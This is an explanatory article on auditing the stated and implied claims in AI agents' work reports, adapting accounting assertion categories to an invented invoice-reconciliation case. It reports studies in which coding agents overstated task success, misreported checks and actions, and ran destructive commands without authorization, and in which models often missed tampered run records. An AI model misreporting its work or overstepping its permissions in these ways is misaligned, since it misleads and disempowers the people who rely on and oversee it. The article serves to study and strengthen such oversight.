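# Verifying the Implicit Assertions in the Outputs of Autonomous AI Agents

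## What auditors mean by an assertion, and what an agent's output asserts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file, post an entry to a ledger or send an email. When it stops, it usually writes a short message about what it did. Someone then decides whether to rely on that message, often without having watched any of the work. Verifying an agent's output means checking whether everything that must be true for that reliance to be safe is true, including the things the message doesn't state.

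Financial statements report events that most of their readers never saw, and the managers who issue them claim more than they write down. Auditors therefore break the statements into separate claims, called management assertions, and test each one with evidence suited to it. The same approach works for an agent's output, though it fits less well. In both settings, an assertion is a stated or implied claim that must be true for an output to be what its author presents it as.

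### Why auditors test assertions one at a time

Suppose a company's balance sheet carries the line "Trade payables: $2.1 million", meaning money the company owes its suppliers. A bank considering a loan to the company will read several claims into that label and number: that these debts exist, that no others are missing, that the amounts are right, that this company owes them and not a sister company, and that none of them is a long-term loan listed under the wrong heading.

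ISA 315, the international auditing standard for finding where accounts are likely to be wrong, relies on claims of this kind. Its Singapore version, ISCA's *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), defines assertions as the representations, "explicit or otherwise", that management makes by presenting its financial statements as properly prepared. Auditors use these assertions to consider the different ways the statements could be wrong.

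They need to do so because a test that catches one kind of error can miss another. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains this to its exam candidates using a company's sales. To check that recorded sales really happened, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. This test catches an invented sale, which has no such documents behind it, but misses a sale that nobody recorded, because that sale is not in the ledger. To find the unrecorded sale, the auditor has to follow the same trail in the opposite direction, from the customer orders to the ledger.

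In another ACCA example, an auditor visits the factory to look at the machines listed in the asset register. This confirms that those machines exist, but not that the register lists every machine. Reading through the repairs account can reveal missing machines, because a clerk may have recorded the purchase of a machine as a repair.

The risk of error also varies between assertions. A company that wants a loan has a reason to overstate its assets and revenue and to understate its debts, so its auditor should spend more effort looking for missing debts than for invented ones. ISCA's standard has auditors assess risk separately for each assertion to decide what kind of tests to run, when, and how many. Under the standard, an assertion is "relevant" if the auditor has identified a risk of material error in it. An error is material if its size or kind would change the decision of someone relying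 on the accounts.

### The categories

In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, observes that management makes assertions "implicitly or explicitly" and sorts them into five categories:

- Existence or occurrence: the assets and debts exist at the date given, and the recorded transactions took place in the period. The machines in the register are standing in the factory.
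- Completeness: the statements include every transaction and account that belongs in them. No unpaid supplier bill is sitting in a drawer.
- Valuation or allocation: the amounts are appropriate. Unsold goods that have gone out of fashion do not appear at the price they would have fetched two years ago.
- Rights and obligations: the company holds or controls the rights to its assets, and the debts are its own. It has title to the warehouse it lists.
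- Presentation and disclosure: the statements classify, describe and disclose their components properly. A loan due in ten years does not appear among the debts due this year.

ISA 315 divides assertions more finely. The UK version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), has two lists of six. For transactions and events during a period, the assertions are occurrence, completeness, accuracy, cut-off, classification and presentation. For balances at the end of a period, they are existence, rights and obligations, completeness, "accuracy, valuation and allocation", classification and presentation.

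Cut-off means that a transaction is recorded in the correct accounting period. According to ACCA, auditors usually test this by noting the last delivery papers at the year-end stock count and tracing them to the invoices, to check that goods received in December are not recorded as January purchases. Classification means that a transaction is recorded in the proper account. For example, a purchase of raw materials should not be recorded under repairs and maintenance. The American list covers both within broader categories, with timing under occurrence and classification under presentation.

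Auditors don't have to use either standard's exact wording. The PCAOB lets them work from different assertions if these are enough to identify the types of error that could matter, and the FRC lets them express the categories differently as long as they cover every aspect. This leaves some room for adaptation, although both standards are about financial statements and neither was written for software agents.

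### What an agent leaves behind

The harness is the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the run record. The run record is the stored log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. It is normally the last thing the agent writes and often the only thing anyone reads.

People's reliance on work reports is clearest in programming, where agents have done long tasks for some time. Developers hand over a job and come back to a report, and a later agent that continues the job may start from the same report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports, drawn at random from real sessions, against the records of the preceding work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%).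 They counted claims that went beyond what the records could support as well as claims the records contradicted, so the figure is not a rate of outright falsehood. It also may not apply to bookkeeping. Still, it is high enough that a reader can't treat a work report as established fact.

One of their cases shows that a single sentence can make both a true assertion and a false one. A user had complained of missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, so an auditor who checked only whether the change had taken place would have passed it.

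Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, makes the same point about a single number. A user asks how many accounts were reachable from a given account during March, according to the data as recorded on March 1. The database returns its default page of 100 rows and a total of 343, and the agent answers "343 accounts". For this answer to be correct, the agent must have understood what "during March" meant, run the query correctly over the right version of the data, and used the total instead of counting the rows on the page. If someone corrects the data on March 10 and a colleague later reuses the saved answer, it may no longer be sound, even though it was when the agent gave it. Zhang calls these conditions obligations and lists nine, each of which can fail while the others hold.

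### The invoice example

The following case is invented. A company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices for March. The agent is to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, correct the ledger where they disagree, and tell the suppliers concerned. It can read the documents, post to the ledger and send email. It comes back with this work report:

> All 1,200 March invoices reconciled. 40 discrepancies worth $84,000 corrected. The 40 suppliers have been notified.

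The task itself is ordinary. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) describes a set of agents that divide up the same steps, matching documents, researching discrepancies and writing to vendors, before the result goes to final approval. Supplier-invoice matching is also one of the uses in COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a body whose framework companies use to design their internal controls. COSO advises them to treat the outputs of generative AI as "assertions requiring evidence rather than facts". It arranges its controls by what the AI is doing, such as extracting data or posting transactions. An arrangement by what the output asserts looks like this:

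| Category in AS 1105 | Carried over to an agent's work | What the invoice report implies |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The reported actions happened, when the report places them, and the things it cites exist | The agent really compared the invoices with their documents. The invoices belong to March. The ledger holds 40 corrections, and 40 notices went out to real suppliers. |
| Completeness | Nothing that belongs to the task is missing from the work or from the report | March had 1,200 invoices and no more. They contained no discrepancies beyond the 40. The agent made no other changes that it fails to mention. |
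| Valuation or allocation | The figures are right, and the work is as good as the report makes out | Each correction has the right amount, and together they come to $84,000. The comparison was careful enough to catch a wrong price or quantity. |
| Rights and obligations | The agent had authority to act, and any commitment it made was one it could make | The agent had permission to change the ledger and to write in the company's name. The corrected sums are ones the company really owes or can claim. The notices promise nothing that the company has not agreed to. |
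| Presentation and disclosure | The words give a fair picture of the work | "Reconciled" means a full comparison and not a glance at the totals. "Corrected" means posted to the ledger and not merely proposed. The report mentions any invoice the agent could not match. |

In the sixteen-word report, "The 40" implies that the forty discrepancies came from forty different suppliers. That may be true, or the agent may have taken the number from the sentence before. The $84,000 is also ambiguous. If some suppliers billed too much and others too little, it could be the sum of all the errors or the net amount after overbilling and underbilling offset each other. The net amount could be small even if the errors were large.

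ISA 315's finer divisions, such as cut-off and classification, are also useful here. An invoice dated March 31 that arrives on April 2 raises a cut-off question, because "March invoices" could mean invoices dated, received or posted in March, and the count of 1,200 depends on which. A correction of the right size in the wrong expense account is a classification error, and adding up the corrections will not reveal it.

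### Where the translation comes from, and where it strains

The table is an adaptation that appears in no auditing standard, and only part of it has a published precedent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from ISA 315 and applies it to claims such as "a person approves every external email". Those are a company's claims about its agent, whereas the table covers an agent's account of its own work, but the questions of occurrence and completeness apply unchanged. Zhao says explicitly that the paper borrows only the structure. It leaves aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, which a professional audit would have to address. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) addresses independence and argues for grading it, partly because an AI auditor and the agent it audits may share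 a model family and so fail together.

Searches up to December 2026 found no published work that applies valuation or rights and obligations to agents. The closest is Zhang, whose nine obligations include correct execution and authorized effects. These overlap with the two categories, but they come from database research and do not follow the auditors' scheme. The table's treatment of valuation and rights is therefore this reference's own extension, as is its reading of presentation.

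Of the five assertions, rights and obligations is stretched furthest from its accounting meaning. In the standards, it concerns who owns an asset and who owes a debt, not whether somebody had permission to carry out a transaction, and ISA 315 does not include rights in its list of assertions about transactions. There is a close precedent in the FRC's text, however, which notes that the management of a public body may often assert, in addition to the usual list, that its transactions followed "law, regulation or other authority", and that an audit may cover this. Whether the agent was allowed to post 40 corrections is a question of this kind.

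The analogy is weaker than it looks in the table, for three reasons. First, double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, and the supplier on the other side keeps books too, whereas an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, as Zhao points out. Second, managers answer for what their accounts assert, but an agent can't be held responsible, which is one reason COSO wants every generative AI tool to have a named owner who is accountable for its outcomes. Third, an accounting framework defines what a fair presentation requires, but no comparable standard defines what an agent must do before it can write "reconciled".

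Zhang describes this last gap in databases. The system can show that a query ran correctly, but it cannot establish on its own that the query was the one the user needed, so that claim stays uncertified until a person or a clarifying question settles it. Likewise, the meaning of "reconciled" for the invoices has to come from what the company asked the agent to do.

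## Writing down the implied claims before checking any of them

Whoever checks the invoice agent's work should turn the company's request into acceptance conditions before reading the agent's work report. Then, before opening any logs, the checker should list the claims the agent stated and the ones it implied, and write beside each claim what would settle it.

Writing down the claims first matters because nobody can choose good evidence without knowing which claim it is meant to test. The PCAOB's AS 1105 treats the relevance of evidence as its relationship to the assertion being tested. A mail log, for example, is excellent evidence that a notice was sent, but it doesn't show whether the amount in the notice was right.

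### From the request to a list

The task contract is the set of acceptance conditions, taken only from the request. The invoice request yields three conditions: the agent compares every March invoice with its order and delivery record, the ledger is corrected wherever they disagree, and every affected supplier is told.

Writing down the implied claims also shows what the request leaves open, such as which invoices count as March invoices and whether a two-cent difference counts as a disagreement. The checker asks the company these questions instead of looking for the answers in the agent's log. Suppose the company says it means invoices dated in March and received by April 5, the day before the agent ran. It adds that version 4 of its payables procedure requires a match on price and quantity and ignores differences of $5 or less.

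Writing down the claims before reading the agent's work report guards against an agent that did part of the job and described it as the whole. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write the contract from the task and a description of the starting state, so that an agent can't shrink its goal to something like passing the tests it was given. *AgentEval* (2026) similarly seals the task, the specification and the rules of observation before anyone accesses the system under assessment. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check web agents, the checking program works from the task instruction, and its code stays frozen during every assessment.

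The checker next lists the stated claims by splitting the work report into pieces that could each be true or false on their own. "40 discrepancies worth $84,000 corrected" contains at least two claims, one about how many corrections are in the ledger and one about what they add up to. In their study of coding agents, Yang and colleagues merged repeated statements of the same point, so an agent that said "done" three times made one claim. They left out general explanations of how a tool works because these are not about the work.

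The checker lists the implied claims by going through the assertion categories one at a time. For completeness, the checker asks what a reader would assume the agent had included, and for rights, what permission a reader would assume it had. The invoice report doesn't mention permission, so only this step puts permission on the list. The checker also uses the task contract, because an agent that presents the job as finished implies that it met every condition in the contract, including any it didn't mention.

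### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes each one, and the decision rule. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four, so we can reject it as unauditable without checking any records.

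Zhao's worked example starts from a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from March 1 to March 31. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment before each of these emails was sent. Checking this takes the agent's own log, an authorization server's list of approvals, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. The auditable version names the system that writes each record because a record is weaker evidence if the party being checked wrote it or could have altered it.

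The idea comes from assurance work, in which a practitioner reports on whether a statement meets given criteria. Zhao adapts it from ISAE 3000, an international standard that requires the practitioner to consider, before taking the job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, on compliance, similarly allows a practitioner to accept an engagement only with reason to believe that the subject allows "reasonably consistent evaluation" against suitable criteria. This is also a good test for an agent's claims, because a claim needs more work if two competent people could reach opposite answers from the same records.

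For claims that every action in scope met a stated policy, Zhao defines three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions conforms.
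- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

The rule is deliberately asymmetric, in that one violating email refutes the claim, but even a thousand compliant ones can't establish it unless something rules out an unrecorded violation. In Zhao's example, the agent sent a document to a press address after somebody had clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The authorization server's log, assumed complete, held no approval, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, the server's log for that hour no longer existed. It might have contained an approval, so the verdict on that email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

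These definitions fit claims about actions and policies. Other claims need their own rules, some of them very simple. For example, someone can test the $84,000 figure by adding up the corrections.

Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. Suppose the checker of the invoices opens the log first and finds that the agent compared only the total on each invoice with the total on the order, and never looked at prices or quantities. A log with 1,160 matching totals looks a lot like a reconciliation, so the checker could easily settle on a meaning of "reconciled" that the log happens to satisfy. A suspicious checker could instead tighten the rule until something failed it. If the records turn up a case that nobody foresaw, such as a credit note among the invoices, the checker can change the rule, but should write down the change and apply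 it to every invoice.

Zhao did not test the method, and the email case is a made-up teaching example. The argument for fixing the rule first therefore rests on logic and long audit practice, and nobody has measured whether doing so leads to better verdicts on agents.

### How the list goes wrong

Vagueness is the easiest fault to spot in a written claim. A checker who reads "The agent reconciled the invoices properly" doesn't know what to look for. Asking what finding would make the claim false fixes this.

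A claim can also combine several parts that need separate checks. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that treated statements with several parts as single units and accepted them on evidence for only some of the parts. A checker could make the same mistake with "The suppliers have been notified of their corrections" by accepting it because the mail log shows that the notices were sent, without checking the amounts in them.

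Splitting text into the smallest possible claims doesn't always help either. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumors. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The score rose from 0.564 to 0.627 when the model saw each smaller claim with the passages relevant to it and a human verdict on that claim. It reached only 0.587 when the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after each smaller claim. On a second collection of claims, where the model had the repeated evidence and no human verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

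The gain of about 0.06 is an upper limit, since a real checker doesn't start with the correct verdict on each piece. Without those verdicts, the model did slightly worse with splitting than without it, even with well-matched evidence. The result also comes from rumors, which are very different from ledgers. Still, it suggests splitting a claim only when a different record or test can settle each part. There is little reason to separate "the agent read every invoice" from "the agent considered every invoice", for example, because the checker would look at the same log for both.

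Narrowing is harder to notice because a narrowed claim is usually precise, checkable and true. Zhao's auditable version of the email claim is narrower than the firm's statement, as Zhao points out. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. Even if that version were supported, the firm could not tell its clients that a person approves every external email. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original wording in the row above the rewritten claim, so anyone can compare them.

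A list of claims can also leave out those that the available evidence can't settle. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the checking program for a task. Its instructions tell the model to derive every check from the evidence that will be available and to skip any requirement this evidence cannot show. That is reasonable for a program, because it stops the model from inventing criteria. But in a list of claims, a requirement that nobody can check should stay on the list, marked undecidable. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether a requirement passed or was never tested.

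In the invoice case, a checker who defines the March invoices as the agent's own list of 1,200 can never find that the agent missed one.

Sun and colleagues use a second model to look for faults of this kind, and a person can make the same two checks. If every condition could hold while the claim is false, a condition is missing. If the claim could be true while a condition fails, that condition is too strict.

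### The claims in the invoice report

All nine claims below apply only to the agent's run on April 6, version 4 of the payables procedure, and invoices dated in March and received by April 5.

| Claim | Source | Category | Records, with their writers | Contradicted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The 1,200 invoices are all the invoices in scope. | Stated | Completeness | Log of incoming invoices (document intake system); the agent's list (harness) | An invoice in scope that is not on the agent's list |
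| 2. The agent compared the prices and quantities on each invoice with its order and delivery record. | Stated, as "reconciled" | Occurrence | Run record (harness); access logs (purchasing and warehouse systems) | An invoice whose order or delivery record the agent never opened |
| 3. No invoice beyond the 40 has a difference of more than $5. | Implied | Completeness | Invoices (suppliers); orders (purchasing); delivery records (warehouse) | One such difference that the agent did not report |
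| 4. The ledger holds a posted correction for each of the 40 discrepancies. | Stated | Occurrence | Posting journal (accounting system) | A reported correction with no posting |
| 5. Each correction brings the ledger to the amount that the order and delivery record support. | Implied | Valuation | Posting journal, orders and delivery records, as above | One wrong amount |
| 6. The sizes of the corrections, up or down, add up to $84,000. | Stated | Valuation | Posting journal, as above | A different total |
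| 7. A notice went to every supplier with a discrepancy. | Stated, but worded from the request | Occurrence | Delivery log (mail gateway) | A supplier concerned with no notice in a complete log |
| 8. The agent had authority for every posting, every notice and any promise in a notice. | Implied | Rights and obligations | Permissions in force on April 6 (system administrator); approvals (finance manager) | One act outside that authority |
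| 9. The work report mentions every invoice the agent could not match and every other change it made. | Implied | Presentation | Run record and posting journal, as above | An unmatched invoice or a change that the report omits |

Claims 3, 5, 8 and 9 appear nowhere in the agent's message. A checker who relied only on the message's wording would not test whether the agent missed a discrepancy or had permission to touch the ledger.

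Claim 7 follows the request because the report's phrase "The 40 suppliers" may be wrong in a harmless way. If the 40 discrepancies came from 31 suppliers, 31 notices would fulfill the company's request, and the checker would record the number as a minor error in the report. Claim 6 defines the ambiguous $84,000 in advance as the sum of all the errors, which is the more natural reading of "discrepancies worth $84,000".

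A single exception contradicts most of these claims, even a $6 difference on one invoice. The verdict does not cover materiality, which is whether a $6 error should stop anyone from relying on the work.

### What coding agents get wrong in their reports

The invoice list comes from reasoning about what could be false, whereas Yang and colleagues collected claims that had turned out to be false. They started from 1,221 problems labeled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real programming sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of pushback fell.

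From these, Yang and colleagues kept the 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or corrected. The records did not show what had happened for 56 of them, so the researchers sorted the remaining 339. Two researchers coded the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa (which discounts agreement by chance) of 0.757.

Overstated task success accounts for 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). Misreported observations account for 45 (13.3%), faulty technical explanations for 42 (12.4%) and misattributed evidence for 28 (8.3%). A claim could carry more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339. The table lists the eleven subtypes in the researchers' order, with one of their cases for each. The last column is an interpretation, since Yang and colleagues did not use accounting categories.

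| Subtype (claims) | What the agent reported, and what was the case | Closest assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported quantitative results (11) | 14 pending to-do files. The folder held 10. | Valuation |
| Misreported action history (13) | Tooltips added in seven places. In one of them the agent had only imported the component. | Occurrence |
| Misreported check outcomes (21) | "All clean", based on one line of a code checker's output. A later check found a formatting error. | Valuation |
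| Source attribution errors (3) | A piece of HTML came from the model selector. It came from another part of the program. | Presentation |
| Object attribution errors (13) | An error message would now show in the card the user had asked about. The agent had edited a different list. | Presentation (classification) |
| Artifact state attribution errors (12) | A fix was "already on that PR", a proposed set of code changes. The PR had merged over an hour before the fix existed. | Occurrence (cut-off) |
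| Overstated completeness (110) | "All changes are in place" for a new dropdown. Other controls on the page still used text boxes. | Completeness |
| Overstated condition handling (71) | The user could now see all serious findings, because the default limit was 20,000 instead of 100. The search page still requested 100. | Valuation (quality) |
| Intermediate results as functional proof (56) | A plugin should start normally, after a test with a stand-in for the real program. It hung on the user's next try. | Valuation (quality) |
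| Unsupported causal explanations (25) | One audio component was causing the silence. No test had singled it out. | None |
| Incorrect technical rules (17) | A tool prints no closing message in trial runs. The user produced a trial run that printed it. | None |

Overstated completeness is the largest subtype, but on this reading valuation has more labels (159) than completeness, mostly because agents described their work as better than it was. Only 13 claims misstate what the agent did or when. In many of the other cases, as with the missing database tables, the agent had really made the edit or run the test. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch the user's pull request wasn't tracking.

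These proportions cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. They exclude any invented check that nobody questioned, so the number of misreported actions may be small partly because users could not see some of them. The random sample of 435 work reports is a better guide to how often reports contain errors, because it did not depend on complaints. In that sample, 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had two or more. The real share could be higher, because reports with claims that the researchers could not resolve still count in the total.

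Yang and colleagues also found that, after a challenge, the median case took three more messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time (the means were 4.29 messages and 12.71 minutes). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely with software that still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had written about it.

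### Where the two lists don't match

The accounting assertions have no category for the 42 faulty explanations. Accounts state and describe amounts, but they don't usually explain what caused them. An agent often does give a cause, and the next person may act on it. If the invoice agent had added that the discrepancies arose because suppliers were using an old price list, the company might have sent out new price lists and considered the matter closed. A checker should therefore add a heading for explanations and ask what evidence distinguishes the stated cause from other possible causes.

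The taxonomy has no category for rights and obligations because Yang and colleagues set out to study whether reports match the records. The omission doesn't mean that agents rarely overstep. In Tang and colleagues' wider set of episodes, the most common problem was that the agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer (38.33%). Many of these constraints concerned style or method, but some agents ran destructive commands without authorization. Even if an agent reports such a command accurately, its implied claim that it had the authority to run it is false.

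The Presentation category also fits poorly, but for a different reason. Nearly every unfaithful claim misrepresents the work, so almost any of the eleven subtypes could go there. The category is useful only if the checker reserves it for reports whose individual facts are right but whose wording or omissions mislead.

### Whether a list helps the checker

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automated checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and uses their taxonomy to guide what it looks for. It receives a work report and the record of the preceding work, identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with excerpts and reasons. The researchers compared it with the same model given the same material and only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

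Across 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 59.71% for the open question. The claims it flagged were also more often unfaithful (90.93% against 78.75%). One agent had reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more items. Only FaithDetector caught this error.

The list of known errors may not explain the whole difference, because the two procedures also differ in other ways. FaithDetector had to work through the report claim by claim and justify each verdict. The model with the open question could mention a few problems and stop, and the scoring counted every claim it skipped as unflagged. Telling that model to examine each claim in turn, without giving it the list, might have removed much of the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of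 the list. That would take a third version of the checker that works claim by claim without the list.

The taxonomy also came from coding sessions, and the test used coding reports from the same collection. The result can't show that accounting assertions would help as much, or that either list would work on invoices. It does suggest that checking each claim in a report against the records works better than asking for a general impression.

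A checker with a list can also become too demanding. In another case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does. The human annotators accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked whether the file existed.

### Sorting claims by their ground

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, divides claims differently. The title is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge, and the proposal is a standard format in which agents attach a checkable record to each important claim. It sorts claims by their ground, meaning what entitles the agent to make them:

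- A measurement rests on an observation or a structured record. The checker fetches the record and compares the value.
- An inference rests on earlier claims and a named rule. The checker applies the rule again.
- An analogy rests on similarity to a known case. The checker recomputes the similarity.
- A citation rests on an authoritative source. The checker fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.

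Each check has a result of verified, rejected or unverifiable, and these roughly match Zhao's three verdicts. In Kadaboina's example, an insurance agent places an applicant in a pricing tier. The applicant's credit score is a measurement, the tier is an inference from that score and other facts, and the text of the underwriting policy is a citation. Someone can later repeat all three checks. None of them shows whether the pricing rule is sound, which Kadaboina leaves to the regulator.

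This division is useful because the type of claim determines the test. An ordinary program can test measurements and citations and get the same answer every time. If a language model judges inferences and analogies, an auditor who repeats the check may get a different answer.

The division provides no way to find claims that the agent never made. Every record in Kadaboina's format begins with something the agent asserted. An invoice that the agent never opened produces no measurement, inference, analogy or citation, so the format would not reveal the omission. The division also leaves out authority, because Kadaboina assigns consent for actions to a companion protocol. Claims 3 and 8 in the invoice list would therefore not arise.

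The two divisions can still be used together. The assertion categories supply the claims, and the grounds suggest how to test them. For example, the ground for the $84,000 in claim 6 is inference from 40 measurements. The checker should confirm the 40 postings before redoing the addition, because otherwise a correct sum of wrong entries would pass.

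## Choosing records the agent did not write

The invoice agent's run record contains 40 calls to the accounting system, each followed by a reply that looks like a confirmation. The accounting system keeps its own posting journal. A checker could use either record to see whether the 40 corrections are in the ledger, but the journal is better evidence because neither the agent nor its harness writes it.

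### What auditors ask of a record

Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Auditors may use information the company produced, but they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them.

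Under the auditing standard AS 1105, answers from a company's own staff are not sufficient evidence by themselves for any relevant assertion, and more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. So a checker learns very little by asking the invoice agent, even twice, whether it posted the corrections.

Outside documents can also become less reliable on the way to the auditor. Companies often hand over shipping papers and purchase orders that they received electronically from others. AS 1105 requires auditors to find out where such files came from and how the company handled them, and then to test either the files for changes or the company's controls over them. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) applies this rule to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. It lets auditors skip the test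 if there is no more than a remote possibility that a change made the files unreliable. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, has also proposed stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is reliable enough to use as evidence.

When an agent attaches a mail log to its work report, the checker receives another system's record through the agent, as when a company hands over someone else's shipping papers. The checker should get the log directly from the mail gateway.

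### Ranking the evidence about an agent's work

The following order adapts these rules to agents and runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Writer | What it can show about the invoices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work report | Agent | What the agent presents as done | It is the thing under test |
| Run record | Harness | Which documents the agent opened, and what it sent to the accounting system | The harness may omit or misstate an entry |
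| Final state of files and systems | The agent and anyone else who changed them; the checker reads it directly | What the ledger holds now | It rarely shows who made a change, or how |
| Records kept by outside systems | Accounting system, mail gateway, purchasing system | Which postings and notices went through, when, and from which account | Each covers only what passes through that system |

The best record still depends on the claim. To learn whether the ledger now holds the right amounts, the checker should look at the ledger. But a correct ledger doesn't show that the agent compared the invoices with their orders, since the amounts could have been right before the agent started. For that claim, the checker needs the run record and the purchasing system's access log.

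The run record is also a mixture of the agent's messages and tool results. The messages are no more reliable than the work report, because the agent wrote both. The tool results came from other systems, but the record holds only the harness's copies of them.

An independent record can still contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in a record at all from whether enough fields survive to reconstruct the action. For example, if the purchasing system's log shows only that the agent's account opened "an order" at 10:02, with no order number, the checker can't match that entry to an invoice.

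The ranking also does not settle every conflict between records. If the run record shows 40 postings and the journal shows 39, the accounting system may have rejected one after acknowledging it, or someone may have exported the journal a minute too early. AS 1105 requires auditors to do the further work needed to resolve such an inconsistency and to consider any effect on the rest of the audit.

### What a reader can learn from the run record alone

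For most agents, the run record is the only detailed evidence anyone has. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present at a run can check it. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove that conduct.

They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not these sixteen. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude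 Code, so it doesn't show what records they keep.

Dai and colleagues then had five of these harnesses run fourteen programming tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for a total of 140 primary runs of at most seven minutes each. Three models then read the harness's records, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code change, neither of which the harness had written. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. Run records are therefore useful for understanding what an agent was doing.

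The models were much worse at judging how good their evidence was. They had to quote the passages they relied on and state whether each rested on anything besides the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. All three models overstated the share of their evidence that had backing beyond the agent's words, by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Even this rule was lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quoted passages came from material the harness had not written.

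To test whether readers notice a false record, the researchers copied 115 records and omitted, rewrote or fabricated one entry in each copy. Readers saw one record at a time and did not know whether it was an original or an altered copy.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
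| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records, so its warnings would be hard to act on. Claude rarely raised a false alarm but missed half of the alterations. The researchers had revised their method of altering records until a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not reliably tell which was which. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to catch.

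Omissions made while the agent is running are especially hard to spot. In another test, the researchers made a harness omit one of the model's replies from its record on 14 runs, and asked two models directly whether each record was faithful. Claude called 7 of these 14 records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Fabrications were easier to notice. When the harness added a statement the model had never produced, Claude flagged all 14 records and DeepSeek flagged 11.

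### A second log outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues placed a logging process at both points. It stored the messages to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. They call the result a ledger, but "outside log" is clearer here.

A program then compared the run record with the outside log. The harness had omitted any entry that appeared only in the outside log, and someone had fabricated or rewritten any entry that appeared only in the run record.

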